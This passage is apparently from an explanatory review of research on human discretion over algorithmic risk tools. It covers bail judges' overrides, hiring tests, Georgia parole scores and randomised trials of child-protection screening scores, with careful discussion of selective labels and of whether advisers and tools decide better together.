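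All of this assumes that the adviser knows exactly how much each household would gain, which the Swedish results suggest is a strong assumption. Pokharel and colleagues expect that an adviser with a rough idea of the gain could still apply a threshold to her best estimate. But they aren't sure that the result about size would hold if her errors stayed the same size while the gains grew or shrank.

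### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive. Because the caseworkers had no scoring tool to override, the researchers fitted a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household, treated its predictions as the caseworkers' routine, and counted any other placement as an override. About 21% of placements differed from the tree's prediction, but some of those differences may be the tree's errors.

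Caseworkers' choices shifted with the space available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the past week, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of moving a household down to shelter against the routine. When about six more than usual had left emergency shelter, those odds were 16% higher. Caseworkers may lower their threshold when places are open, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that they use what is available.

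Overrides were more common on Mondays than later in the week, and the odds of an override were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year starts. The model predicts this kind of early spending when very large gains are rare. But staffing or a different mix of households after the weekend could produce the same pattern. Pokharel and colleagues also tested whether overrides became more sensitive to spare capacity as the budget year went on, and found no evidence that they did. They present the calendar patterns as descriptive.

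In the records, households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing were less vulnerable than others with the same predicted placement and had larger estimated gains from the move, which looks like allocation by benefit. Households that they moved down to shelter were also less vulnerable than others with the same predicted placement, but their estimated gains were not unusual, which looks more like putting need first. The same caseworkers may have prioritised benefit when giving a place in transitional housing and need when withholding one.

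## Do overrides beat the algorithm when they are measured?

Even when an adviser's aims are clear, her overrides can do more harm than good. Comparing cases where advisers overrode the tool with cases where they followed it can be very misleading. In the American city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail hearings, judges released many defendants whom the tool had recommended detaining. These defendants were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss a court date or face a new arrest than those released on the tool's advice. But the tool had already scored them as riskier, so they would probably have done worse even if every override had been sensible.

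The comparison also leaves out cases where a judge detained someone the tool recommended releasing, because nobody finds out what that person would have done outside jail.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The records show an outcome only for people who received a certain treatment, such as release, and the decision-makers under study chose who received it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

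In an invented example, a tool gives 100 defendants the same low score and recommends releasing all of them. A judge releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends, which the researchers call pretrial misconduct.

| | Defendants | Misconduct if the judge spots real warning signs | Misconduct if the judge detains people at random |
|---|---|---|---|
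| Released | 80 | 8 (recorded) | 8 (recorded) |
| Detained | 20 | 10 (never seen) | 2 (never seen) |
| All, if released as the tool recommends | 100 | 18 | 10 |

The court's files would look the same whether the judge spotted real warning signs or picked people at random. Her 20 overrides would have prevented ten cases of misconduct if she spotted real signs, but picking at random would have prevented only two and put 18 harmless people in jail.

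A common shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that this ignores anything the judge knew that was not in the tool's data. In the example, the shortcut always gives 10 in 100, so using it means assuming from the start that the judge has no useful private information.

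Without the shortcut, the records alone show very little about whether judges do better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that none of the detained defendants in their data would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the tool was 98% under one assumption and 0% under the other. Newer statistical work has the same difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of answers for cases where the judge sees more than the record. A single answer requires assuming that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded details.

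### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by using the court's system for assigning judges. They studied a mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Its bail court sits day and night and judges rotate through it, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on the time of the arrest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

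Suppose one judge releases 85% of her defendants, and 14% of those she releases commit misconduct. To compare her with the tool, the researchers find the score cutoff at which the tool would also release 85%. Using the tool's official cutoff instead would mix up how much risk she accepts with how well she can tell who is risky. If she ranked defendants by risk in the same order as the tool and only wanted a different cutoff, she would release the same people as the tool would at the matched cutoff, and the two misconduct rates would be equal.

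Write $M_j$ for the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ releases, and $s(j)$ for the cutoff that gives the tool the same release rate. $M_{s(j)}$ is the misconduct rate we would see if the court released everyone with a score at or below that cutoff. The effect of the judge's discretion is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

A positive number means her overrides made decisions less accurate. The court's files contain $M_j$, but $M_{s(j)}$ has to be estimated because judges detained some of the people below the cutoff.

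If judges are assigned to cases almost at random, they all see a similar mix of people below the cutoff. If one judge had released all of them, her misconduct rate would be the missing number. Usually no judge releases everyone, but some come close. Suppose that three judges released 80%, 90% and 95% of the people below the cutoff, and that 10%, 11% and 11.5% of those they released committed misconduct. These points lie on a straight line, and extending it to a release rate of 100% gives 12%. The judge in the example had a rate of 14%, so her overrides raised misconduct by two percentage points.

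The researchers did this with all 62 judges, at a series of cutoffs matching release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They compared each judge with the tool and corrected for chance, since some judges had heard only a few hundred cases. Most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show how well that judge had done, so the main results are shares of judges.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, judges must be assigned effectively at random, and the researchers confirmed that different judges saw similar defendants once they accounted for the shift and the date. Second, it must be reasonable to extend the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Third, judges must aim only to keep misconduct as low as possible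 for the number of people they release. Standard methods that use random assignment effectively assume that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct, but this method does not. Rambjer's comparison of Swedish advisers with their tool used the same approach.

### What the judges' overrides did

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with using the tool alone at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% estimates in the abstract of the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

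The comparison with the tool is more precise than the comparison with chance. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share is very likely at least three quarters. The estimated share who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could be as low as about 42%.

It may seem hard to believe that experienced judges could do worse than a coin toss. The court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of them committed misconduct. Extending the line to everyone gave an estimate of 14.7%. For both numbers to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them safer than the people the judges let out. But the 14.7% could be off by two points in either direction, so the figure for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.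 (Releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct, but not the amount. There would be about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.)

Money may be part of the explanation. Judges in this city often set bail, and a defendant typically has to pay 10% of the amount to get out. The study counts anyone who can't pay as detained. Liu and colleagues note that bail decisions in general set only the amount, and release then depends on whether the defendant can raise it. If a judge ranks two people equally and sets the same bail for both, but only the riskier one has savings, the riskier one is released and the other is detained.

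Strict judges also don't seem to have detained the right people, since the defendants they released had a misconduct rate no lower than those released by more lenient judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar finding from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared judges with a machine learning model. The stricter judges in that study jailed additional people from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

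The differences between judges weren't just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When the earlier half predicted that a judge's misconduct rate would be one point higher than the tool's, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the later half. They also tested a more sophisticated algorithm, which would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points and outperformed about 95% of judges.

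But a stable record doesn't mean that a judge's use of discretion is fixed, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises much of this research for assuming it is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct barely changed. Recommendations may also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, as Albright argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

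The result also depends on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations on whether to require cash bail with the decisions of judges working alone. The recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and seemed unnecessarily harsh.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained everyone else. The stronger group therefore included more than the 10% of judges who beat the tool, and some of its members probably did worse. Overall, though, the stronger group's misconduct rate was about 1.5 points below the tool's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

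The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, for people with similar scores and records. The researchers then trained models to predict each group's release decisions from the tool's own inputs, and estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always decided as the models predicted. It would have been nearly the same for both groups, and slightly higher than under the tool. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. So the difference between the groups seems to come from how they used information the tool lacked.

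Most of this information was in a written report, which listed the tool's inputs, the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim. Judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, which was held by video, generally lasted under five minutes and rarely included questions from the judge. The weaker judges were more likely than the stronger ones to detain people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whom the officer had flagged or who were charged with violence against an adult, and these facts do predict misconduct.

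The two groups also set different conditions. For defendants with the same score, weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money bail. Stronger judges were more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points), pretrial supervision (12.8 points) and orders to stay away from a victim (7.2 points).

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to require money bail. Stronger judges were more likely to give high ratings to mental health, substance use and financial resources, and less likely to give them to demographic factors, especially race.

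The weaker judges also overreacted to another defendant's violent case. Over the next four shifts, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed. Defendants released after such a case were no less likely to commit misconduct than those released before it, so the additional people detained don't seem to have been the riskiest.

The researchers call all of this evidence suggestive, and some of it is weak. The survey asked judges what they think matters, which may not be what influences their decisions. With 28 respondents, the differences are also barely large enough to notice. The estimates for the models that include the written report are imprecise.

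The conditions could also explain some of the stronger judges' advantage. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. Ordering helpful conditions would still be a good use of discretion, but a court that wanted to copy it would need to teach judges about treatment as well as risk.

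Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only one of several characteristics that showed a clear relationship, and there were only 62 judges.

### Were the judges trying to do something else?

A judge might knowingly release a higher-risk defendant because the defendant has a job to lose or children to look after. The fixed-rate comparison would count this as a mistake. Researchers call it an omitted payoff problem when the decision-maker cares about something the measured outcome leaves out.

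Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law in this city doesn't allow it. Bail judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. Their mandate is much narrower than that of sentencing judges, who may also consider punishment and deterrence, or that of an employment service that wants to help both the neediest and those who would benefit most.

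The researchers also checked for signs that judges had aims the comparison had missed. Results were similar for each kind of misconduct, so a greater concern about violent crime than about missed court dates does not seem to explain the judges' performance. When the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Judges who accept more risk for some defendants, such as the young, could look bad overall but should still do well when the comparison covers only young defendants or only older ones. The researchers repeated the analysis by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who did better on one tended to do better on the other.

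These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain most of the result, but they can't rule out every aim. For example, a judge who makes exceptions for parents of small children would be hard to detect unless the data recorded who has children. The researchers accept that if judges did have such aims, the results would show that the judges fell short of their legal mandate, but not necessarily that they predicted badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study in which Rambachan assumed much less about what judges want. He could establish systematic prediction mistakes for only some judges, though for at least 20%. His dataset was different, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

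Some people would keep the judge's discretion even if it raised misconduct. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that we may value individual attention from a human decision-maker because it seems morally better or more legitimate than a rule. But defendants don't always get much individual attention. The same paper cites Dhami and Ayton's finding that a simple decision tree using a few cues could reproduce British bail decisions quite well. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge had usually decided before the defendant appeared on the screen.

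That is also a reason to be cautious about applying these results to Marta's adviser, who talks to people before she decides and can ask follow-up questions. The bail judges mostly saw one or two pages of someone else's notes.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, asked a similar question about private employers. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked.

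The main measure of success was how long employees stayed, because turnover was expensive. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and they had spent their first weeks in paid training. New hires stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, so its ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then counted how often each manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That counts as two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over the two remaining greens. The maximum would be six, if the manager hired both yellows over all three greens, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires was 22%.

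Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Their hires also produced no more per hour, so the managers do not appear to have been trading length of service for productivity, though output data were available for only about a quarter of hires.

This design is weaker than the one in the bail study. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location and accounting for the mix of applicants. Another limitation is that they compare managers with each other and don't estimate how the test would have done alone. Their result suggests that many exceptions were mistakes or reflected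 bias, but some could have been good decisions.

The bail study found no relationship between how often judges overrode the tool and how well they did. An agency therefore can't assume that the advisers who override most make the worst overrides.

### Parole officers in Georgia

The most favourable evidence for overrides comes from parole. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. A tool scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Parole officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level.

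To compare similar people, the study kept only the 8,352 cases with scores next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers made 1,254 harsh overrides and 941 lenient ones. Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the tool, 55% of those with a harsh override and 63% of those with a lenient one. Harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than following the tool, depending on how the study adjusted for background, criminal history and supervision. Lenient overrides were not associated with a statistically significant difference.

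Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify people who need closer supervision, and can safely relax it for others. The paper's regressions compare people who had an override with people who didn't, adjusting for what is in the records. Although the paper describes officers as randomly assigned, its regressions don't use differences between officers as the bail study used differences between judges.

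They argue that any remaining bias probably makes harsh overrides look worse than they are, because officers chose them for people with more violent histories. But those people were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences, which could easily mean they were less likely to be rearrested whatever the officer did.

Everyone on parole is in the community, so the selective labels problem here is that the records show whether police rearrested each person only under the level of supervision that person received. A harsh override raises that level. If closer supervision reduces rearrest for everyone near a cutoff, officers could have achieved the same reduction by choosing whom to override at random.

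To show that the officers' judgment improved on the score, the study would need to compare their stricter placements with the same number assigned by score alone, and likewise for their lenient overrides. Without these comparisons, the Georgia figures are better evidence that extra supervision may work than that officers know who should get it.

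## Does a risk score help advisers who keep the final say?

The bail and parole studies compared advisers' overrides with a tool's recommendations. Many child-protection agencies give their staff a score but no recommendation. These agencies need to know whether the same advisers decide better with the score than without it.

A teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a concern to a hotline, and a worker writes it down. A team then reads the report alongside the family's history and decides, usually within about 15 minutes, whether to send an investigator. If the team decides not to, the family may never learn that anyone reported them.

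Researchers call it complementarity when an adviser and a tool together decide better than either would alone. To show it, a study has to compare the pair with the adviser alone and also with the tool alone, which is much harder.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The most detailed evidence comes from *Better Together*, in which Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial they ran with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. It lasted 17 months from November 2020. The trial randomly assigned each household, the first time it came up, to a group whose scores the team could see or a group whose scores it could not. The household stayed in that group if it was reported again.

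The tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. It uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past dealings with child protection, and turns the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The chance of removal is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. If you pick one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, the first has the higher predicted risk about 76% of the time.

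The tool uses information that workers could nearly always look up themselves, and it doesn't use the new report. So the score gave the team a summary of the family's history, and the team also had the caller's account of what had just happened.

Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning. A team member read the report aloud, someone (usually the supervisor) checked the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Checking the score was optional, but the teams' notes record it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

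Grimon and Mills tracked what happened to the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. The agency's own files would have been a poor measure, because the agency can't confirm abuse in a family it never visits. The researchers counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier studies had linked to abuse or neglect, and averaged them into a "harm index". The index is in standard deviations, a unit based on how much children in the group without scores differed from one another.

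| Hospital outcome | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
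| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the individual declines has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value for the combined index is just under 0.05. Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other children, and the improvement in the index was about a ninth of that gap.

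The researchers had registered the six outcomes before they analysed the hospital data, but not this way of combining them. A simpler count of visits in any of the six categories fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The share of children with extremely high harm (the top 1% of the index) fell by about 60%, but the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance either.

The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose teams should have seen a score. Those children did about as well as the group without scores, which supports the main finding. However, neither removals nor later reports to the hotline changed significantly, though the trial was too small to estimate the effect on removals precisely.

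These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier drafts. Since those drafts, Grimon and Mills have dropped 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. They have also corrected a software error that had made the reduction in health gaps between groups of children look highly significant.

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool, and the centre also supplied the trial's scores and random assignments. The trial is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. These ties are a reason to want a replication by an unconnected team, although the hospital records came from outside both the agency and the centre.

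### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score. In both groups, the rate was nearly the same for high-scoring and low-scoring children, so having the score did not lead teams to investigate more of the high-scoring ones.

Children with high scores did go on to suffer more harm, but Colorado law ties the decision to investigate to the new allegation. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a long history doesn't justify one if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. In the year before the report, investigators had already seen 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might not have added much. Grimon and Mills think that teams were considering who would benefit from an investigation as well as who was at risk, though they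 infer this from the pattern of decisions.

The evidence that teams chose better comes mainly from the children they did not investigate. Suppose 10 of every 100 reported children will be hurt unless somebody investigates, and teams investigate 30 of the 100. If teams find three of the ten without the score and five with it, the number of children hurt falls from seven to five. The number of investigations doesn't change, and the average score of the investigated children might not either.

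Grimon and Mills found that, among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, although the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. Since random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, and none of these children were investigated, the teams with the score were most likely better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The investigators themselves didn't have the score, so it shouldn't have made them look harder.

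A score may improve decisions even if high-scoring children are no more likely to get a visit, because it may prompt the team to ask what the history was about and whether anything has changed. Two children might both score 18 because of a violent stepfather. In one family he left two years ago, and the new report is about a missed dental appointment. In the other, a neighbour has noticed that he is back. The score is the same for both children, but asking those questions could help the team choose between them.

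The teams' notes fit this explanation. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate". The changes are small, and the researchers chose the word lists to match their ideas about how the tool might work. They also trained a model to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had seen a score, and it did only slightly better than chance.

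Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills marked cases as complex in three different ways:

| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in harm index in complex cases | Change in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| The discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| The child had a relevant hospital visit in the past 180 days | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

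They suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a long, messy file, which left them more attention for the new report. That would matter most in hard cases. But the children in those cases also had more hospital visits to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the score helped equally with every kind of decision.

It's also unclear how much the score's actual value mattered. Grimon and Mills accept that seeing any score might have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a cheap checklist might have had some of the same effect.

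### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because the law wouldn't have allowed it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result that such a rule could have achieved. The steps were as follows:

1. Take the children whose teams saw no score, and rank them by the score the tool had calculated.
2. Assume that the rule would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated.
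3. Sort the children into four groups, according to what the team did and what the rule would have done.
4. Estimate each group's harm under the rule.

| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Use the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| **The team did not** | Subtract the assumed benefit of a visit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

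Where the team and the rule agree, the hospital records already contain the answer. The top-right assumption is generous to the rule, because it lets the rule cancel visits without hurting anyone. The bottom-left group needs a guess about how much good a visit does. If $y_i$ is a child's recorded harm, $R$ is the assumed benefit and $H_{\min}$ is the index for a child with no relevant hospital visits, the estimate is

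$$\max(y_i - R,\; H_{\min})$$

The minimum matters because an investigation can't prevent hospital visits that wouldn't have happened. Suppose 14 of the 20 children in this group have no relevant hospital visits and the other six have two each. If an investigation prevents up to one visit per child, the rule prevents six visits.

Nobody knows the true value of $R$, so Grimon and Mills tried a range. For any benefit below one standard deviation, the teams with the score had less harm than the rule did in its best case. For larger benefits, the two were about equal. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the gap between children who went into foster care and those who didn't.

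However, the difference between the teams with the score and the rule's best case isn't statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the first half of complementarity, that teams did better with the score than without it, more firmly than the second, that they did better than the score would have done alone. Grimon and Mills conclude that the combination would outperform automation, but this comparison can't establish that. In their favour, a real score-only rule would probably do worse than its best case, because some of the visits it cancelled would have protected a child.

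The comparison also provides no evidence that the rule outperforms teams working without a score. The rule's apparent advantage comes from assumptions that allow it to match or beat those teams but never to do worse.

Grimon and Mills also considered a hypothetical rule that perfectly identified the children who would suffer the most harm. It would have done better than the teams that had the score if a visit prevented more than half a standard deviation of harm. No real tool could predict that well, but one that took the new report into account might come closer than the one they studied.

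A less drastic option is to leave most decisions to the teams but require a visit whenever the score is very high, much as Allegheny County does by default. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had decided not to investigate. When teams had no score, these children's harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for the group without scores. When teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the improvement). Compulsory visits might therefore have prevented a lot of harm when teams had no score, but there was much less left to prevent once they had it.

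The results on race are less certain than the others. Among children with below-median scores, teams that couldn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with a similar score. When teams could see it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and splitting them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. The reduction in the gap is encouraging, but the estimate of its size could be far off.

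### Where supervisors followed the score more closely

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score with the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

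In Colorado, the score seems to have helped teams choose among children with similar scores. In Northampton County, help shifted towards the children with the highest scores. Both changes can be useful, but an extra foster placement is a much more serious intervention than an extra visit and isn't a benefit in itself.

Fewer later reports are a good sign, though they are harder to interpret than fewer injuries. Reports could fall just because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents people had been reporting. They also depend on who notices a family and decides to call. The first version of Allegheny County's tool predicted new reports as well as removals. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could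 reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

### A western county where the effects faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, its teams could display the score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. The researchers used this accident to estimate the tool's effect, with about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. (Each record is one child in one report.)

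The teams there could take no action, choose an informal assessment or open a formal investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan found that with the score, teams took up fewer low-risk reports and sent some families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They didn't take up more high-risk reports. The effects were small and shrank over time, even though teams recorded using the score more often. Perhaps staff had learned from the score, or perhaps they looked at it and then ignored it. The researchers also suggest that the predictions may have become less accurate after the pandemic.

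This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. Morning and afternoon teams saw somewhat different reports, and after the tool arrived the morning teams took up 48% of them, compared with 37% in the afternoon. It is hard to tell whether that gap changed when the tool arrived, because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings throughout the earlier period. The results also vary with the method. In a simple comparison, teams that used the score took up more reports than teams that didn't (46% against 39%), but in the researchers' main regressions they took up fewer of the low-risk and medium-risk reports.

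Vaithianathan, who developed the Colorado tool, co-wrote this study too, so her involvement hasn't guaranteed an enthusiastic result.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score predicted removals much better than the teams' decisions did. This suggests to them that giving the score more weight could improve decisions, though they acknowledge that the score ignores the current allegation. But teams don't choose investigations in order to predict removals. In the Colorado trial, the teams' decisions were also almost unrelated to the score, yet they got better at finding children in danger when they had it.

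### What teams said about the scores

Unlike the other studies, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the teams' discussions. They cover 207 reports at 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. Only some of the teams could see the score, and they looked at it after they had discussed the case and reached a view.

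If the score fitted the decision, the team said so and moved on. Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with them.

Scores in the middle of the 1 to 20 range got little attention. One team couldn't decide about a complex case and checked the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help. Another caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number", and a third found such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the score itself. The score therefore gives these teams little help in some of the cases where they most want it.

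Caseworkers noticed extreme scores more, especially when the scores contradicted the team's view. They then usually explained why the tool was wrong. Some said it gave too much weight to the past. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Others suspected that it put too much weight on particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and didn't account for the parents having been sober for two weeks. Caseworkers also cited context that the tool lacked, for example that a family already had a social worker, or that the child didn't sleep at the home of the parent with the alarming record.

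Many of these explanations are sound. The tool did leave out the new report, and a recent divorce or a parent's decision to stop taking medication could change the risk. But the same limits apply to every score, including the ones the teams agreed with, so a team that considers them only when it disagrees with a score will learn very little from the tool.

Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more scrutiny. In one, a team had decided against investigating an unclear allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, it reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable and alerted the colleagues handling that case.

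The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant relationship, which they take as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The transcripts are good evidence of that, but the statistical test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Colorado trial found similarly little relationship between scores and investigations in the group whose decisions improved.

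A small set of meetings in one county can't show how often scores change decisions, and the staff knew researchers were recording them. But the results of a randomised trial of the same county's tool by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman fit the transcripts fairly well. As Eiermann and colleagues summarise it, teams with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial couldn't detect effects on the children, partly because of the pandemic and partly because families could switch groups when someone reported them again.

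### What could reconcile these results

| Study | When advisers got the score | Decisions about high-scoring children | What happened to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | After hearing the report, before deciding | No more investigations | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm |
| Baron and colleagues | With the case records | More placements and services | Fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | During the team meeting | No more investigations | Conflicting figures on later reports |
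| Eiermann and colleagues | After reaching a first view | Rarely changed | Not measured |

Differences between the tools probably don't explain much, at least for the three that screening teams used. All three predict removal from home within two years, give a score from 1 to 20 and leave out the new report. The teams kept the final say in every case.

The Colorado teams may have done well partly because the tool left out the new report, so they knew what important information they had that it lacked. Grimon and Mills cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of many experiments, which suggests that people and algorithms combine better when people have more expertise at the task and know where they have it. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly remembered that the score only summarised history. Some Douglas County staff, by contrast, admitted that they hadn't read the training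 materials or didn't know which records the tool used. In discussions, teams there often overlooked that it left out parents' criminal records. A team that doesn't know this can't tell whether the score already reflects a recent arrest.

The lack of a prescribed action may help too. A team that sees a score of 19 can treat it as a reason to look again at the history, without having to accept or reject an instruction. The western county's screen made the scores slightly more like instructions by colouring them from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and below each change of colour and found that crossing from orange to red made a formal investigation more likely, although most of the other changes made no difference.

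Group discussion may also help, since one person can notice what another has missed. In the Colorado trial, some gaps between groups of children narrowed more when larger teams used the score. But the county didn't assign team sizes at random, and larger teams didn't clearly prevent more harm. The teams in Douglas County and the western county also decided together, so group discussion alone can't be enough.

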